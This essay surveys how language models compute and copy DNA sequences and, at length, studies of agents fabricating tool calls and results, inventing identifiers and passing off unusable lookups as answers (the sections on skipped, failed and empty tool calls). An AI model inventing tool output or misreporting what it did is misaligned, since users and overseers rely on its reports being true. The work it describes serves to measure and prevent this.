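GPT-4's 55 tokens leave room for little more than the answer. GPT-5 generated more than forty times as many and was nearly always right. Because the two models differ in many other ways, comparing o4-mini with itself at different effort settings is cleaner. It made far fewer mistakes when the setting allowed more reasoning. At high effort, about 90% of its output was reasoning that came before the answer.

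Length alone doesn't help, as Qwen-2.5-32B wrote a lot and got nothing right. Some of its answers may have failed because of their format, since the scoring program gave no credit to answers without the required tags. The figures for o4-mini at low effort also contain an error. If 86% of its answers were perfect, their average similarity to the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be at least 0.86, but the reported average is 0.76.

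Hou and colleagues also varied the amount of working directly, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and sequences of length 20. Their software cut the working off at a set number of tokens, or added the word "Wait" if the model tried to stop early. In one run with 256 tokens, the model had reached only the third letter when its working ended. It answered anyway:

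| | |
|---|---|
| **Correct complement** | CATCAGCACACCATAAAAGC |
| **Model's answer** | CATCCGAGTTGTGCAACTGC |

The first four letters of the answer are correct, but only nine of the twenty match the correct sequence overall. The answer has the right length, and nothing in it marks where the model stopped working out the letters and began inventing them.

Average results improved with more working up to about 2,048 tokens, then got worse. With 8,192 tokens, the model wrote the correct complement of an RNA strand but kept checking. During one check it copied the strand with two extra letters at the front, and it ended up giving an answer of 24 letters instead of 20. In another run it confirmed each of a protein's codes but still left out a P near the end of its answer. It also added a C that didn't belong there, which made the total length correct, so counting the letters would not have revealed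 either error.

### Longer tasks, with and without tools

Biologists often need more than a complement. To find which amino acid is at position 65 of GFP, a model has to locate letters 193 to 195 among 717, and a miscount by one letter gives a different codon. To predict where a restriction enzyme will cut, it must find every copy of a short site, such as GAATTC for EcoRI. A program finds this string wherever it occurs, but a tokenizer may split it as GAA | TTC in one place and G | AATT | C in another.

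*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on tasks of this kind. Its sequence section, SeqQA2, has 400 questions of 20 types and requires the model to state the answer, whereas the earlier LAB-Bench used multiple-choice questions. Where many answers are valid, as in primer design, a program checks whether the proposed primers would work. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and each ran both alone and with tools such as web search and code execution.

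Tools substantially raised scores on sequence questions and narrowed the gaps between models. They helped especially with calculations such as GC content, the share of letters that are G or C. The M13 primer's GC content is 9 out of 17, or 53%, which is easy to count by hand, but the same count is tedious for a gene. All models still scored lowest on questions that depend on a particular stretch within a longer sequence, such as identifying an amino acid or designing primers. They did better when judging a sequence as a whole, for instance how repetitive it is.

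Length mattered in the cloning questions, where inputs often have 3,000 base pairs or more. Cloning means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier, usually a ring of DNA called a plasmid. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 seemed to do better when the sequence came in a file than when it was in the prompt. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to the long inputs. A script can read a file directly, but to process a sequence from the prompt, a model may first have to copy every letter into the tool call.

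Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, give exact figures for newer models on the same 400 questions. They compared each model answering alone with the same model inside Bioinfoysis, a harness that they built for biological data analysis:

| Model | Alone | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.8% | 69.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.5% | 66.0% |
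| GPT-5.5 | 64.8% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly two thirds of the questions correctly without a tool. At that accuracy, a user wouldn't notice from the answers that a tool call is missing, but the model is still wrong far too often to go without one. The table doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because Bioinfoysis also plans the work in steps, stores intermediate results and supplies written instructions for common analyses. The averages in the report's abstract are also lower than those in its results table, so small differences between the models deserve little weight.

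Some of the remaining errors with the harness came from misreading the question, which running code on the correct sequence doesn't prevent. Others were answers in the wrong units or format. Shao and colleagues also found design questions with several valid answers, so an answer could be biologically sound and still differ from the one the scoring program accepted.

A model labelled "with a tool" may also have worked out its answer unaided. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a system that searches the life-science literature and adds the passages it finds to a model's prompt, and tests it with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the older multiple-choice sequence questions. Before each search, the software removed the DNA and protein sequences from the query, because they add noise to a keyword search. The model then answered in one go. The retrieved text might explain what a restriction site is, but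 it couldn't contain the result for the user's sequence. The model still had to work that out itself, although a log would include a successful search just before the answer.

Whole cloning projects remain hard even with tools. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current systems on 65 tasks, most of which asked for a complete laboratory protocol. The finished plasmids in these protocol tasks had a median length of 5,400 base pairs. All the systems could run Python and use a standard library for handling sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 30.6%, and the others scored between 8.6% and 22.2%.

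Wrong letters don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores. In one task, the systems submitted 39 sets of DNA constructs. In 38 sets, the four constructs included were built correctly, but all 39 lacked a fifth that the experiment needed as a control. Other plans failed because two primers, each matching the correct sequence, couldn't work in the same reaction. Results also varied between systems on simpler jobs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all five attempts at putting GFP into a particular carrier, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in none.

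BenchBench-Cloning can't show how accurate these models are without tools, because all of them ran with tools. For the protocol tasks, a simulator executes the submitted steps and checks the final plasmid. It accepts a correct primer whether a script returned it or the model worked it out unaided.

### When a skipped tool call goes unnoticed

Short sequences are where a user is most likely to check an agent by hand, and also where a model does best without a tool. A rough calculation shows how misleading this can be. The DNA and RNA examples printed in the SubTokenTest paper have 42 and 39 letters. Suppose that GPT-5's 97% applied to strands of 40 letters and that errors were independent. The chance of a perfect answer for n letters would then be

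0.97^(n/40)

which gives the following results:

| Sequence | Letters | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| M13 primer | 17 | 98.7% |
| GFP | 717 | 58% |
| A typical plasmid from BenchBench-Cloning | 5,400 | 1.6% |

Even if the agent never ran its reverse-complement script, a user who tried ten primers of this length would have an 88% chance of finding no mistakes. If the agent also skipped the call for GFP, its answer would be wrong about 40% of the time.

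The numbers for long sequences are only an illustration, and the real ones could be much better or worse. The test included protein codes and no reversals. Errors may also cluster, as they may in recall. For example, a model that loses its place in a run of identical letters may get everything after that point wrong. The model may also cut its working short. If the test sequences averaged 40 letters, GPT-5 wrote about 60 tokens per letter, and at that rate GFP would take more than 40,000 tokens. Measuring accuracy on long sequences therefore requires testing the model on long sequences with the tools switched off.

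Similarly, in arithmetic, a model usually writes the leading digit of a sum first, although a carry from further right can change it. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that models use a shortcut, looking only one digit ahead. This works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more, because the carries become more complicated. Testing such a model only on sums of two numbers would therefore make it seem better at addition than it is.

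### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

Researchers have also used addition to compare what a model computes with what it writes about its method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One path produced a rough total near 92. The other worked like a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two results single out 95. The model then described its method as the standard one taught in school.

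Training plausibly explains the mismatch between how a model adds and how it says it adds. People's writing often explains the schoolbook method, and a model learns to reproduce those explanations. It learns to add separately, through adjustments that make the correct digits more probable, so its calculation need not resemble its explanation. Other models may add in other ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of spiral, and they propose that the models add by rotating positions on it.

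None of this work involved DNA, so it can't show how a model finds a reverse complement, but the same mismatch could arise there. If asked how it got ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC, a model will probably say that it reversed the primer and swapped each letter for its partner, because textbooks explain it that way. It could say the same if it had recalled the whole sequence. Steps the model wrote out before its answer are more useful, because a reader can at least check each of the seventeen columns.

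## Answering when no tool has returned a usable result

A model can recall a sequence only from its training text, and can compute one without tools only from letters in its context. Some sequences are in neither place because they exist only in a database. Suppose a user asks an agent for the GFP sequence in plasmid P-117, which is recorded in a laboratory's internal database. The plasmid may carry the natural jellyfish gene, EGFP or a version that someone altered last month, and only the database entry shows which. If no usable entry reaches the context, the model should say that the lookup failed. It may instead write out a well-known GFP sequence or invent one. Either would pass for a database entry, since the common GFP genes are all about 720 letters long.

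What the model has in front of it depends on where the lookup failed:

| What went wrong | What the context holds when the answer begins |
|---|---|
| The agent has no database tool | The instructions, which may mention the database, and the user's question |
| The model wrote a call that never ran | The instructions, the question and the call for P-117 |
| The call ran but returned nothing usable | The instructions, the question, the call and a tool result without a usable sequence |

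Even when no tool has returned a usable result, nearly everything in the model's context suggests that a sequence comes next. In training text, a database record often follows soon after a request for it, so "The GFP sequence in P-117 is ATG" is a likely continuation whether or not a lookup took place. The model may also write "The lookup failed", with a probability that depends on its training and the rest of the context.

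### No tool connected

An agent can lose its tools without any sign in the chat window, for instance when a server goes down. The harness then gives the model an empty list of tools. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, may still require the model to look up every sequence.

*AgentAM* reproduced this situation in engineering. The system helps engineers choose laser settings for 3D-printing steel, using Claude Opus 4.5 and tools that predict, among other things, how much material will spatter. With the tools connected, every spatter value the researchers scored matched a tool's output. They then gave the model the same 145 prompts five times each, with the same system prompt but no tools.

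The model did not state in any of these 725 runs that it couldn't reach its tools. In 80.4% of the runs, it fabricated a tool call, written as ordinary text that no program would execute. Most of these replies stopped after the call, so a user would have received markup and no answer. In 17.5% of all runs, the model also wrote a tool result and reported the numbers in it as predictions. One result gave a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval, although the real tools return a volume. In the case of P-117, the model would similarly write a call to the plasmid database, invent an entry with a 720-letter sequence, and present that sequence as the laboratory's GFP.

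The system prompt contained an instruction to use tools for every quantitative answer, which made a tool call the obvious way to begin. The researchers suspected that this instruction encouraged the fake calls, so they tried two other prompts. The first gave only the assistant's role. The fake calls disappeared, but in 90% of the 505 runs that asked for predictions, the assistant still gave numbers, verdicts or recommended settings, and it never mentioned that it had no predictive model to consult. The second prompt added an instruction to say when no such model was available and not to invent its outputs. With this prompt, the assistant disclosed that it had no predictive model in 80% of its answers, though in most of those it still gave estimates. In another 16%, it answered without disclosing this.

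An engineer can treat a labelled estimate with caution, but this is harder with a DNA sequence because a biologist who copies the letters into an order form does not copy the warning.

Another safeguard tested was an answer guard, a filter that runs outside the model. If no tool has returned a usable result, the first version blocks any reply that contains tool-call markup or a spatter or melt-pool value with its unit. It blocked all 612 replies with fabricated markup and none of the 29 replies in which the connected agent had good reason to answer without a tool. It missed 49 replies to requests for predictions, mostly because the invented facts, such as the spatter index, had no units. Under the role-only prompt, it blocked only 12% of the replies.

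A broader version caught 62% of the undisclosed answers under that prompt, but only 11% under the prompt that asked for disclosure. Most of the answers it missed under the disclosure prompt were verdicts stated in words. The researchers tried a rule against such verdicts, but it would also have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate replies.

DNA sequences would be easier to filter in one respect, because runs of thirty letters drawn only from A, C, G and T hardly ever occur in ordinary prose. A harness could hold back any such run that appears in neither the user's message nor a tool result. This filter would miss claims made in words, such as "P-117 carries the natural GFP gene", and would also hold back correct sequences that the model had worked out without a tool.

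*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares Opus 4.5 with two later models on a related test. (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model.) The prompts apparently called for abilities that the model didn't have in that conversation. Opus 4.5 avoided hallucination in 35.1% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 26.0% and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. According to the summary, the earlier models frequently wrote tool calls and results as if a shell or database had run, while Mythos Preview said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Mythos Preview did much better, but it still hallucinated in about 15% of cases.

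### A call that never runs

Normally the harness stops the model after it writes a tool call, as GeneGPT's loop did. If nothing stops the model, it keeps writing, and the most probable text after a call is often a result or an answer.

That happened on a large scale in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, where Bhaskar Gurram tested 13 mostly older models on weather, calendar, medical and shopping tasks with simulated tools. In his harness, the model wrote a line beginning with "Action" to call a tool and a line beginning with "Final Answer" to finish, and it could write both in one reply. The harness checked for a final answer first and, if it found one, ended the episode without running the action. For P-117, such a reply would contain a correct database call and, directly below it, an answer with a GFP sequence. A reader skimming the reply would naturally assume that the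 sequence came from the database call.

Gurram counted a run as fabricated if no tool had returned anything and the answer still stated a result or action that only a tool could have supplied. The share ranged from 0% to 42.5%. These are some of the models:

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
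| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |

The figures in the last column are minimums because the fixed rule Gurram used to find fabricated results missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged in the same runs. By the language model's count, adjusted to exclude placeholders, Gemini 2.0 Flash fabricated results in 65.5% of its runs.

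The harness was involved in nearly all of these cases. The nine proprietary models had 469 runs in which no tool call took effect, and in 462 of them the model had written an action and a final answer together. The open model Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. The rates in the table therefore can't be applied to today's agents, which mostly run in other harnesses.

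The fact that the tools were simulated matters less. In a separate trial, Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. The models fabricated results in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference that chance could explain. No tool returned anything in the runs with fabricated results, so the realism of the tools' output could hardly have mattered.

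Scoring only the final answer can hide the problem almost completely. Many test sets, including this one, have reference texts that describe the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without giving the correct temperature. A common shortcut marks an answer correct if it shares certain words with the reference, so a made-up forecast for Mumbai passes. Gurram compared this shortcut with a program that checks which tools ran, with which inputs, and whether the values in the answer match the correct tool output. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of cases and scored 63.4% by the shortcut but 5.6% by the program.

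Human annotators made the same mistake. Three of them judged 100 runs against the reference texts and agreed closely with one another. The program could check 85 of those runs, and it disagreed with the majority of annotators on 18. Judging by the correct tool outputs, the program was right in 16 of these cases, and the other two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. A biologist who judges whether an answer "looks like GFP" is in much the same position.

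Some harnesses handle a failed call better by putting an explicit rejection in the model's context. The blog post *Better Models* describes newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, adding made-up fields when they call the coding agent Pi's editing tool. Pi rejects the call and prompts the model to try again. This takes extra time, but the model can correct its call before it answers.

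The page *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarises complaints from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code can run several tool calls at once, and if one fails, it may cancel the others, which then return nothing or a cancellation notice. According to one complaint, Opus 4.8 responded to this by inventing the missing output and an instruction from the user. According to another, the model began to describe results before the tasks had finished. Some users wrote that the problem went away when they switched back to Opus 4.7.

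These are user reports, told second-hand on a site that sells a handbook on the subject. They can't show how often this happens. The site's explanation is a guess that the model fills in a missing result with what it expected. But results could easily go missing in DNA work too. If an agent fetches ten plasmid entries at once and loses nine because one name was misspelt, it is left with one real sequence that could serve as a pattern for the other nine.

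### A call that returns nothing usable

A tool can run correctly and still return no answer. For example, if the sequence field in the entry for P-117 is empty, the tool may return the status "ok" along with the empty field. This is an unsignalled failure, meaning the call is marked as successful but its result doesn't answer the question. If the plasmid server were down instead, the harness would usually pass on an error message.

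Sethi and Kenzhebayev built a test around this difference. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as those of banks, warehouses and hospitals, each asking for one exact value, such as an account balance. The harness forced the model to call a tool, and every call, including retries, returned an unusable result. In 336 of the questions, the tool was not supposed to provide the requested value, so the model could truthfully refuse on those grounds. The main results cover only the other 688.

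The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old. Under a typical deployment prompt, with an instruction to base the answer on the value that the tool returned, 14.10% of its responses were "dishonest" in the researchers' terms. All but one of these stated a value that the tool had not supplied in usable form. The exception withheld the value but gave a false reason for doing so. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure. In the table, the middle column translates each type into a lookup of P-117:

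| Type of failure | What it would look like for P-117 | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Value redacted | The sequence field contains "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | The sequence field contains stray symbols | 23.3% |
| Value out of date or unavailable | The tool returns an old version of the entry | 18.6% |
| Field missing | The entry has a name and a length but no sequence | 14.0% |
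| Result empty | The search finds no entries | 8.1% |
| Result cut off | The entry breaks off before the sequence | 3.5% |
| Server error | The tool reports an error | 0% |
| Timeout | The tool reports that it ran out of time | 0% |

When the result contained an explicit error, the model reported the failure every time. All the dishonest responses came from the six types with the status "ok". Redacted and corrupted values led to the highest rates of dishonesty, perhaps because the result then has something where the answer should be.

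The 45.3% covers more than invented values, because the researchers' definition of fabrication includes passing on unusable content. Both "The current balance is [REDACTED]" and an invented balance count. A biologist would immediately spot a placeholder like [REDACTED] in a DNA sequence, but passing on bad content is more dangerous when it still consists of letters. In the test, results broke off before the value, which may have made the gap easy to notice. The test included no case like a GFP sequence that breaks off after 400 letters, which looks much like a complete one.

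The deployment prompt wasn't the only cause, since 10.17% of responses were still dishonest under a neutral prompt with no instruction about tool results. Sethi and Kenzhebayev also examined nine software frameworks for building agents, and none of the supplied prompts included instructions for what the model should do after a tool failure. Of the three prompts they tested, CrewAI's, which has the firmest requirement for a final answer, produced the highest rate of dishonest responses, at 24.67%, although its test procedure differed somewhat. Three other models also fabricated more often under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

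The scoring may be biased, because a larger Gemini model labelled the responses and language models tend to favour text that resembles their own. The researchers checked its labels against one human annotator's on only 30 responses, though the model found all ten fabrications in that sample. They also built the tool failures by hand, so 14.10% isn't an estimate of how often agents fabricate results in ordinary use, where most calls succeed.

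Even a successful result can lack a fact that the answer needs. In *AgentAM*, when a user asked for laser settings beyond the range the tools covered, the tool used the nearest permitted values and reported them, but not the full range. In 8 of 50 such runs, the model supplied its own range, for example 160–240 watts instead of 160–430. After the researchers added the range to the tool's output, the model stated it correctly in all 50 runs. The same kind of gap occurs when a user asks for a plasmid's sequence and a similarity search returns its name, length and match score, but no DNA letters. The model then has all the other details of a convincing answer.

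Gurram tested a harder case, in which the tool returns a valid result for the wrong question. After the model wrote its first call, his software replaced one input with another valid one, such as changing London to Manchester, and ran the altered call. He compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points after rounding. Among pairs in which the altered run made calls and none failed, the increase was 44.7 points.

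The models seldom recovered. In 286 pairs, the answer was right without the change and wrong with it, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the correct input. A request for plasmid P-117 that fetched P-171 would be even harder to catch than a forecast for the wrong city, because a forecast normally includes the city's name, whereas a GFP sequence contains nothing that shows which plasmid it came from.

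Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini seemed almost unaffected, but they were not reliable. They ran so few tools successfully that the software rarely had a call to spoil. A panel of three language models judged the same pairs against the reference texts and found an overall effect of only 2.5 points. Earlier versions of Gurram's study had relied on such judgements, and he has since withdrawn several claims from those versions.

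### Training, instructions and harness design

Training may make guessing worthwhile in the first place. Developers train models partly by grading their answers. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so even a hopeless guess costs nothing. This is the argument that Kalai and colleagues made in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A penalty changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns on average

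p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, as in the GeneTuring study's overall score, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model might reach that for the natural GFP gene. For the sequence in P-117, where it would have to guess the version as well as recall the letters, its chances are much worse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes examples from training that fit the argument. Anthropic used other Claude models to review tens of thousands of training transcripts, and it reports a clear increase in fabricated information, especially where a task lacked the information needed to solve it. In one transcript, a user asked for the price of three water heaters from online catalogues, as a dollar figure only. The model, which had no tools, called its figures "pure speculation" in its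 reasoning and then answered $8,400.00. In another, it chose 300 as the safest answer, based on an assumption about which result the problem's author had intended.

The water-heater request left no room for an explanation. An instruction to "reply with the sequence only" would have the same effect, and it is a natural request when the next step is to paste the letters into another program.

These transcripts don't establish the cause, because the review describes what the model wrote under one training scheme and doesn't compare schemes with different penalties for wrong answers. Fabrication seen during training may also be absent from the finished model. Anthropic tested the released version in about 2,900 simulated investigations and found that it misrepresented files and tool outputs less than Sonnet 4.6 did, and made fewer false claims of having completed a task. These scores compare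 models and don't give a rate for ordinary use. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's announcement describes the overall level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. That measure is too broad to show much about tool results, and Opus 4.8 is the model in the Claude Code complaints.

A learned habit of guessing also can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash reported every explicit error truthfully. Its training and the kind of question were the same, but its behaviour changed with a few words in the tool result.

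Whether the model reports a failed lookup seems to depend on the instructions and the rest of the context. The model can report an error message if the result contains one, but when the status is "ok" and the prompt demands an answer, nothing in the context suggests that "the lookup failed" is an acceptable reply. Sethi and Kenzhebayev tested this by adding one requirement to the deployment prompt, that the model write a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED before answering. The rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse. An instruction to verify the result, without a set way to report a failure, lowered the rate only to 6.54%.

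Putting the status line first probably helps, because the word FAILED is then already in the context when the model begins its answer, which makes a confident value a much less likely continuation. In *AgentAM*, the prompt asked the model to disclose a missing tool but didn't prescribe a first line, and most answers with this disclosure still contained estimates. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

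Part of the drop to 0.87% may have come from a list that the added text also included of what counts as a failure, such as empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. This list closely matches the failures in the test. The effect was smaller, though still large, with the frameworks' own prompts. With CrewAI's prompts, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on questions that the researchers had held back for this purpose. Because every tool result in the test was unusable, the experiment can't show how often the status line would make a model reject a good sequence.

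Harness design is the explanation with the most direct evidence, at least for calls that never run. A harness that accepts a tool call and a final answer together can end the episode before the tool returns a result, and Gurram's records show this in individual runs. He suggests stopping the model after each call, rejecting a final answer that follows a call the harness hasn't run, or using the model's built-in format for tool calls.

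The harness fault leaves the model without a tool result, but how often it then fabricates one also depends on the model. Gurram used a language model as a judge, which found a fabricated result in 28 of 30 runs without a tool call for GPT-4.1-mini and 29 of 120 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models had the same harness and prompt, so the difference must come from the models. The 14.10% in the other experiment arose without such a fault, because every call ran.

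A harness can also turn unsignalled failures into signalled ones. Sethi and Kenzhebayev propose this as a next step and expect it to reduce dishonest responses, but they haven't tested it. For DNA the check would be simple. Before passing on the entry for P-117, the harness could confirm that the sequence contains only valid letters and matches the length given in the entry, and return an error if not. This would catch an empty or redacted field, stray symbols and a sequence that breaks off after 400 letters. It would miss an outdated entry or a complete, valid sequence from the wrong plasmid.

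## Real tool calls with remembered inputs or altered outputs

An agent can call the right tool, get a valid result and still give the user a sequence that the tool didn't compute from the intended DNA. In the standard loop, the model writes both the tool's input and the final answer, so it can introduce an error at either step. If it types a remembered sequence into the call, the program runs correctly but on the wrong DNA. If it changes a letter while writing the answer, the user gets a sequence that no program returned.

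### A correct program with the wrong input

Suppose a user asks for the reverse complement of the laboratory's M13 forward primer (-20), which is stored in a file that the agent can open. Instead of opening the file, the model writes a script, shown here in simplified form:

```
primer = "TGTAAAACGACGGCCAGT"      (typed from memory)

answer = ""
for each letter in primer, from last to first:
    add the letter's partner to answer

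print answer
```

The model has recalled the other "M13 forward" primer, which has an extra T in front. The loop starts with the last letter, T, writes A, continues to the front of the primer, and prints ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTACA. This is the correct reverse complement of the eighteen letters in the script, but it is one letter longer than the user's primer. The call succeeded and the model may copy the output perfectly, so the only error is in the script's first line.

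A safer first line would be:

```
primer = read from "primers.txt" the entry "M13 forward (-20)"
```

The program now gets the letters from the file, without the model writing them. The model could still choose the wrong file or entry, but a person can check a short name much more easily than a string of DNA. If the model had typed the correct seventeen letters from memory, the answer would have been right, but only because the model remembered them correctly.

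How much a wrong input matters depends on the calculation. For example, the model might type the 24 letters of EGFP compared earlier when the user means the same stretch of the natural GFP gene. A script that translates the letters would still return the correct eight amino acids, so the mistake would do no harm. A script that measures GC content would also run without an error, but it would return 67% instead of 38%.

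A model can also type an accession number from memory. This code identifies a record in a public database, and if one digit is wrong, it may well match another record. The database then returns real DNA from the wrong gene. The record's title would normally reveal the mistake, unless the script extracts only the sequence.

### Invented identifiers in tool calls

No study appears to have counted remembered inputs in DNA work. The closest figures come from manufacturing. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) tested an agent on data from six simulated plants. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and received 72 everyday questions, such as which failures were most common at the bonding station. To answer, it had to call a tool with an identifier from the plant's own system, such as S4 for the aerospace plant's bonding station.

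When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented 31 of the 72 values, or 43%. The invented values sounded sensible, such as TABLET-PRESS-1 for a tablet press. The share ranged from 33% to 50% across the six plants, but these differences mean little with only 12 questions per plant.

Chethan had first noticed the problem while developing the system. The agent searched for failures at "BOND-1", a station that didn't exist, and the database returned no rows. It took this to mean there were no failures and reported excellent quality, although the real bonding station had the highest rate of quality reports on its line that week.

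The paper is inconsistent about what happened after the invented values. The text attributes 27 empty results to the 31 invented identifiers, but the results table lists 27 empty results as a separate group of valid queries. The 43% figure is the same in the text and the table. Chethan, who works for Siemens, warns against generalizing from that figure because the test used a single model.

When the tools accepted only identifiers from a list, no call ran with an invented one. This follows from the design, because the software checks each call before running it. If the model writes BOND-1, the software rejects the call and returns the six valid codes, and the model can then choose S4. Chethan expects that a plain list of allowed values would prevent most of the inventions, even without the information about each station that the system also supplied.

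A laboratory could use the same check for plasmid names. It would stop a request for a plasmid that isn't in the database, but not a request for P-171 when the user asked for P-117. The check wouldn't work on DNA sequences, because a reverse-complement program has to accept any string of A, C, G and T. Given a misremembered primer, the program returns a new sequence of the expected kind, rather than an empty result like the one for BOND-1.

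In *Claude invented my gene IDs*, a newsletter writer who signs as Tommy describes asking Claude Code to highlight certain genes on a plot. He gave their usual names, but the data used Ensembl identifiers. Claude Code invented identifiers in the right format, and he saw no error message. He noticed because he checked a table of the real identifiers and a gene he knew should be more active was in the wrong place on the plot. This is one user's account, so it can't show how common the problem is.

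### How a model copies from its context

Once a tool has returned a sequence, the model still has to copy it. Some language systems in the 2010s had a dedicated mechanism that selected a position in the source text and copied the word there. Today's large language models are mostly transformers, which usually lack one and learn to copy during training. Their "attention" lets the calculation for the next token draw on information from earlier tokens.

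*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the usual explanation of how transformers copy, which goes back to work by Catherine Olsson and others in 2022. Parts of the network called induction heads find an earlier place in the context that matches the latest tokens, then make the token that followed them there more probable. If the tool result contains ACTGGC and the model has just written ACTGG, the induction heads make C more likely to come next.

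This works well as long as the latest letters occur only once in the source. The M13 reverse complement, ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC, contains CGT twice. The first is followed by C and the second by T. A model that matched only three letters could continue from the wrong one:

| What happens at CGT | Sequence in the answer | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| The model continues from the correct place both times | ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC | 17 |
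| At the first CGT, it continues from the second | ACTGGCCGTTTTAC | 14 |
| At the second CGT, it continues from the first | ACTGGCCGTCGTCGTTTTAC | 20 |

One more preceding letter would distinguish the two copies of CGT, because the first comes after a C and the second after a T. Current models match tokens rather than single letters and rarely make this kind of mistake on a string this short, but it becomes more likely when the repeated stretch is long.

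Short matches are common in DNA because it uses only four letters. A given four-letter string occurs about 717/4^4, or 2.8, times in a random DNA sequence as long as the GFP gene, but only about 0.0016 times in random text of the same length that uses all 26 letters. Chance matches of twelve letters are practically absent even in DNA, so real repeats are the greater difficulty. In the tag of six histidines, CATCATCATCATCATCAT, the letters before each CAT look much the same, and the model has to keep track of how many it has written. A copy with five or seven CATs keeps the codons after the tag in the same reading frame, so the rest of the protein looks normal.

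Near-identical sequences cause another problem. Suppose the agent has retrieved both the natural GFP gene and a variant that differs only in its 65th codon, which is ACT instead of TCT. The first 192 letters are identical, so matching the preceding DNA can't show whether a T or an A comes next. The model has to use something else, such as the label above each sequence. If it picks the wrong letter, the rest of the sequence is still correct because the two genes differ only at that letter. No published experiment appears to have tested this case with DNA.

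### How well models copy long strings

Guo and colleagues measured copying in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5. They gave the models strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters and asked for an exact copy, with 50 strings for each length and type. The models copied random strings almost perfectly. They did much worse on strings with long runs of one letter and on strings made up of a single letter, often writing far too many letters or stopping too early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of its 250 single-letter strings, but always returned something for random ones.

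This is encouraging for most genes. GFP, for example, has no long runs of a single letter, so a good current model can probably copy it from a tool result. However, the test strings used 26 letters rather than four, and each prompt contained only one string. The runs were also far longer than those in a typical gene, averaging about 100 letters. A tag of six histidines is a much easier test, and the figures don't show how often models miscopy one.

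The same researchers trained small transformers from scratch to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, a model with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent the order of tokens, copied 97% of random strings but on average only 26% of strings made of one repeated letter. The result for repeated letters varied widely between three training runs.

An even smaller model copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters because it had a better way to track position. Its first layer could encode each letter's distance from the start of the string as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Letter 717 has the remainders 2, 3, 2 and 2, while letter 718 has 3, 4, 3 and 3. Two positions share all four remainders only if they are a multiple of 5,005 letters apart. On random strings, the model averaged 98% between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, then dropped to 0.35% at 5,008.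 This strongly suggests that the model used position, rather than matching letters, to find the next letter to copy. Its results also show that a transformer can copy strings accurately despite long repeats.

Repetition alone can also cause copying errors. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, a 2025 paper on how pretraining affects copying, found that models perfectly copied passages from recent scientific papers. When they copied shuffled "Lorem ipsum"-style placeholder text, which repeats the same words, the output sometimes became misaligned with the original. There were often only a few misaligned stretches, but some could be very long.

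Small models make mistakes even without long repeats. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to copy random strings from made-up security-key files. Like DNA, these strings have no meaning from which a model could guess a missing character. An answer counted only if every character was correct:

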